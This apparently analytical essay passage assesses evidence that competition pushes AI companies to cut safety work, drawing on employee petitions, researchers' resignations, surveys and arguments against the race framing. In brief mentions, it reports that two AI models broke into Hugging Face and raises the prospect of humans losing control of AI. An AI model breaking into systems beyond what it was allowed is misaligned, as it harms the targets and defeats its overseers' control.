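A signature also doesn't measure how strongly a person feels the pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race". His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced, and another colleague, Joseph Krisciunas, called his own endorsement "conflicted". Each counts as one signature, and someone who has never felt pressure to rush might also sign because an emergency brake seems sensible. To measure the pressure, a researcher would have to ask a random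 sample of employees how often they had cut safety work short because of a rival.

Employees are more reliable sources on automation, at least of their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for suggestions, but that he now writes none and instructs Claude to run his experiments. There is little reason to doubt this, though METR's trial with software developers suggests that people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable.

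The signatories add less to what outsiders can already learn about dangerous capabilities. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited the hacking benchmarks CyberGym and ExploitGym, whose results are public.

### People who resigned

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation in September preceded the company heads' calls to slow down, was one of the July signatories. Six weeks after signing, he said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he criticised both for focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

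Coxon left two months before he would have received his first shares in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up those shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

Coxon, whose resignation was the best known of the year, said he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His statement is evidence against the view that competition has already made the company less careful. But he feared that even a careful company would eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind.

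Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He and Coxon could both be right, because a company can cut no corners and still go too fast, as in Gan's model.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because his job gave him a close view of how OpenAI handled safety. But a company's culture can fail for reasons unrelated to competition, and OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in gives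 its reply some support.

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023. That count is weak evidence of whether companies are becoming less careful, because employees who are satisfied with their company's precautions rarely make the news.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to develop faster. According to The Next Web, the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. That decision was already public, so the statement is more a judgement of Anthropic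 than new evidence.

A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had given Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of any company it assessed. Its grade for existential safety was only a D+, the same as OpenAI's. Much of the argument about Anthropic comes from some people judging it against its rivals and others against the level of care they think is needed, and it could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

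### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can reach people who would never sign a petition or resign, but most researchers ignore them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of whether people think AI could have experiences, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Only 582 people took part, 6.2% of those who received the emailed invitation. If 60% of such a group gave the same answer, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from about 4% to 98%, though the real error is probably much smaller. The organisers told people only that the survey was about AI, which reduced one source of bias because nobody could decide whether to answer based on the exact topic.

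In the neighbouring field of software engineering, 58% of researchers in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) reported pressure to link their research to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers. One wrote that a funding proposal had to mention generative AI or the applicant would seem irrelevant. This shows that funding can push researchers towards a fashionable subject, but not that they have to beat a benchmark score, since they can work on the subject without entering a leaderboard. The eight interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues are a tiny sample, but they address the pressure to beat benchmarks more directly.

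Many researchers expect automation to eventually bring very fast progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Because this forecast concerns a later stage of AI and was made before coding agents became useful, it is much weaker evidence about present acceleration than METR's measurements at Anthropic.

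### The argument that there is no finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States and China are not in a race that either could win. The space race had a clear end when astronauts reached the Moon, but AI rivals can keep improving their systems indefinitely. In the professors' view, a country that took the lead could keep it permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival.

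Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads are short because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up can therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as the lead in stealth aircraft, but those depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy.

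Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would be an exception in which a small lead grows with each round of improvement. They expect diminishing returns, and limits on hardware and electricity that would give competitors time to catch up.

Of the four claims, they dispute only the one about automation, and only in its strongest form. They do not discuss whether researchers are rewarded for benchmark scores, and they describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. They firmly agree that racing makes people careless, and call this their greatest concern, but they deny that the prize for winning justifies the risk.

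Their argument is about countries and applies less well to companies. A four-month lead may matter little to a government planning for decades, but it could matter a great deal to a company about to sell shares. Leaks could make a race between companies safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly they happen. Instant leaks would remove the reason to hurry, as complete openness does in Gan's model. But if discoveries take months to leak, the leader still gains something by going first, and its rivals stay close enough to tempt it to cut safety.

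Rendall and colleagues, who worry about an AI race, accept part of this criticism. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that the United States could provoke the race it says it is in. But they think a system that improved itself quickly enough might give one country a decisive advantage. Even if that fear is mistaken, governments might act on it, for example by being quicker to attack in a crisis. This is a good reply on the question of carelessness, because people take risks for a prize they believe in, even if it does not exist. Rendall and colleagues also point out that humans could lose control of an AI system whichever country built it.

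### The argument that society changes slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for instance, still has to retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

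This view mainly weakens the inference that faster research leaves less time for safety, though one can hold it without rejecting any of the four claims outright. If society takes years to adopt each new ability, doubling the speed of research does not halve the time to prepare for its effects. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks also weakens the claim about dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology.

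Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which could slow economic change. Slow adoption is a better reason for calm about jobs than about hacking or loss of control. A criminal can use a hacking tool without retraining a workforce, and an AI system can cause damage before anyone outside the company that built it has adopted it. Nolan reported that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
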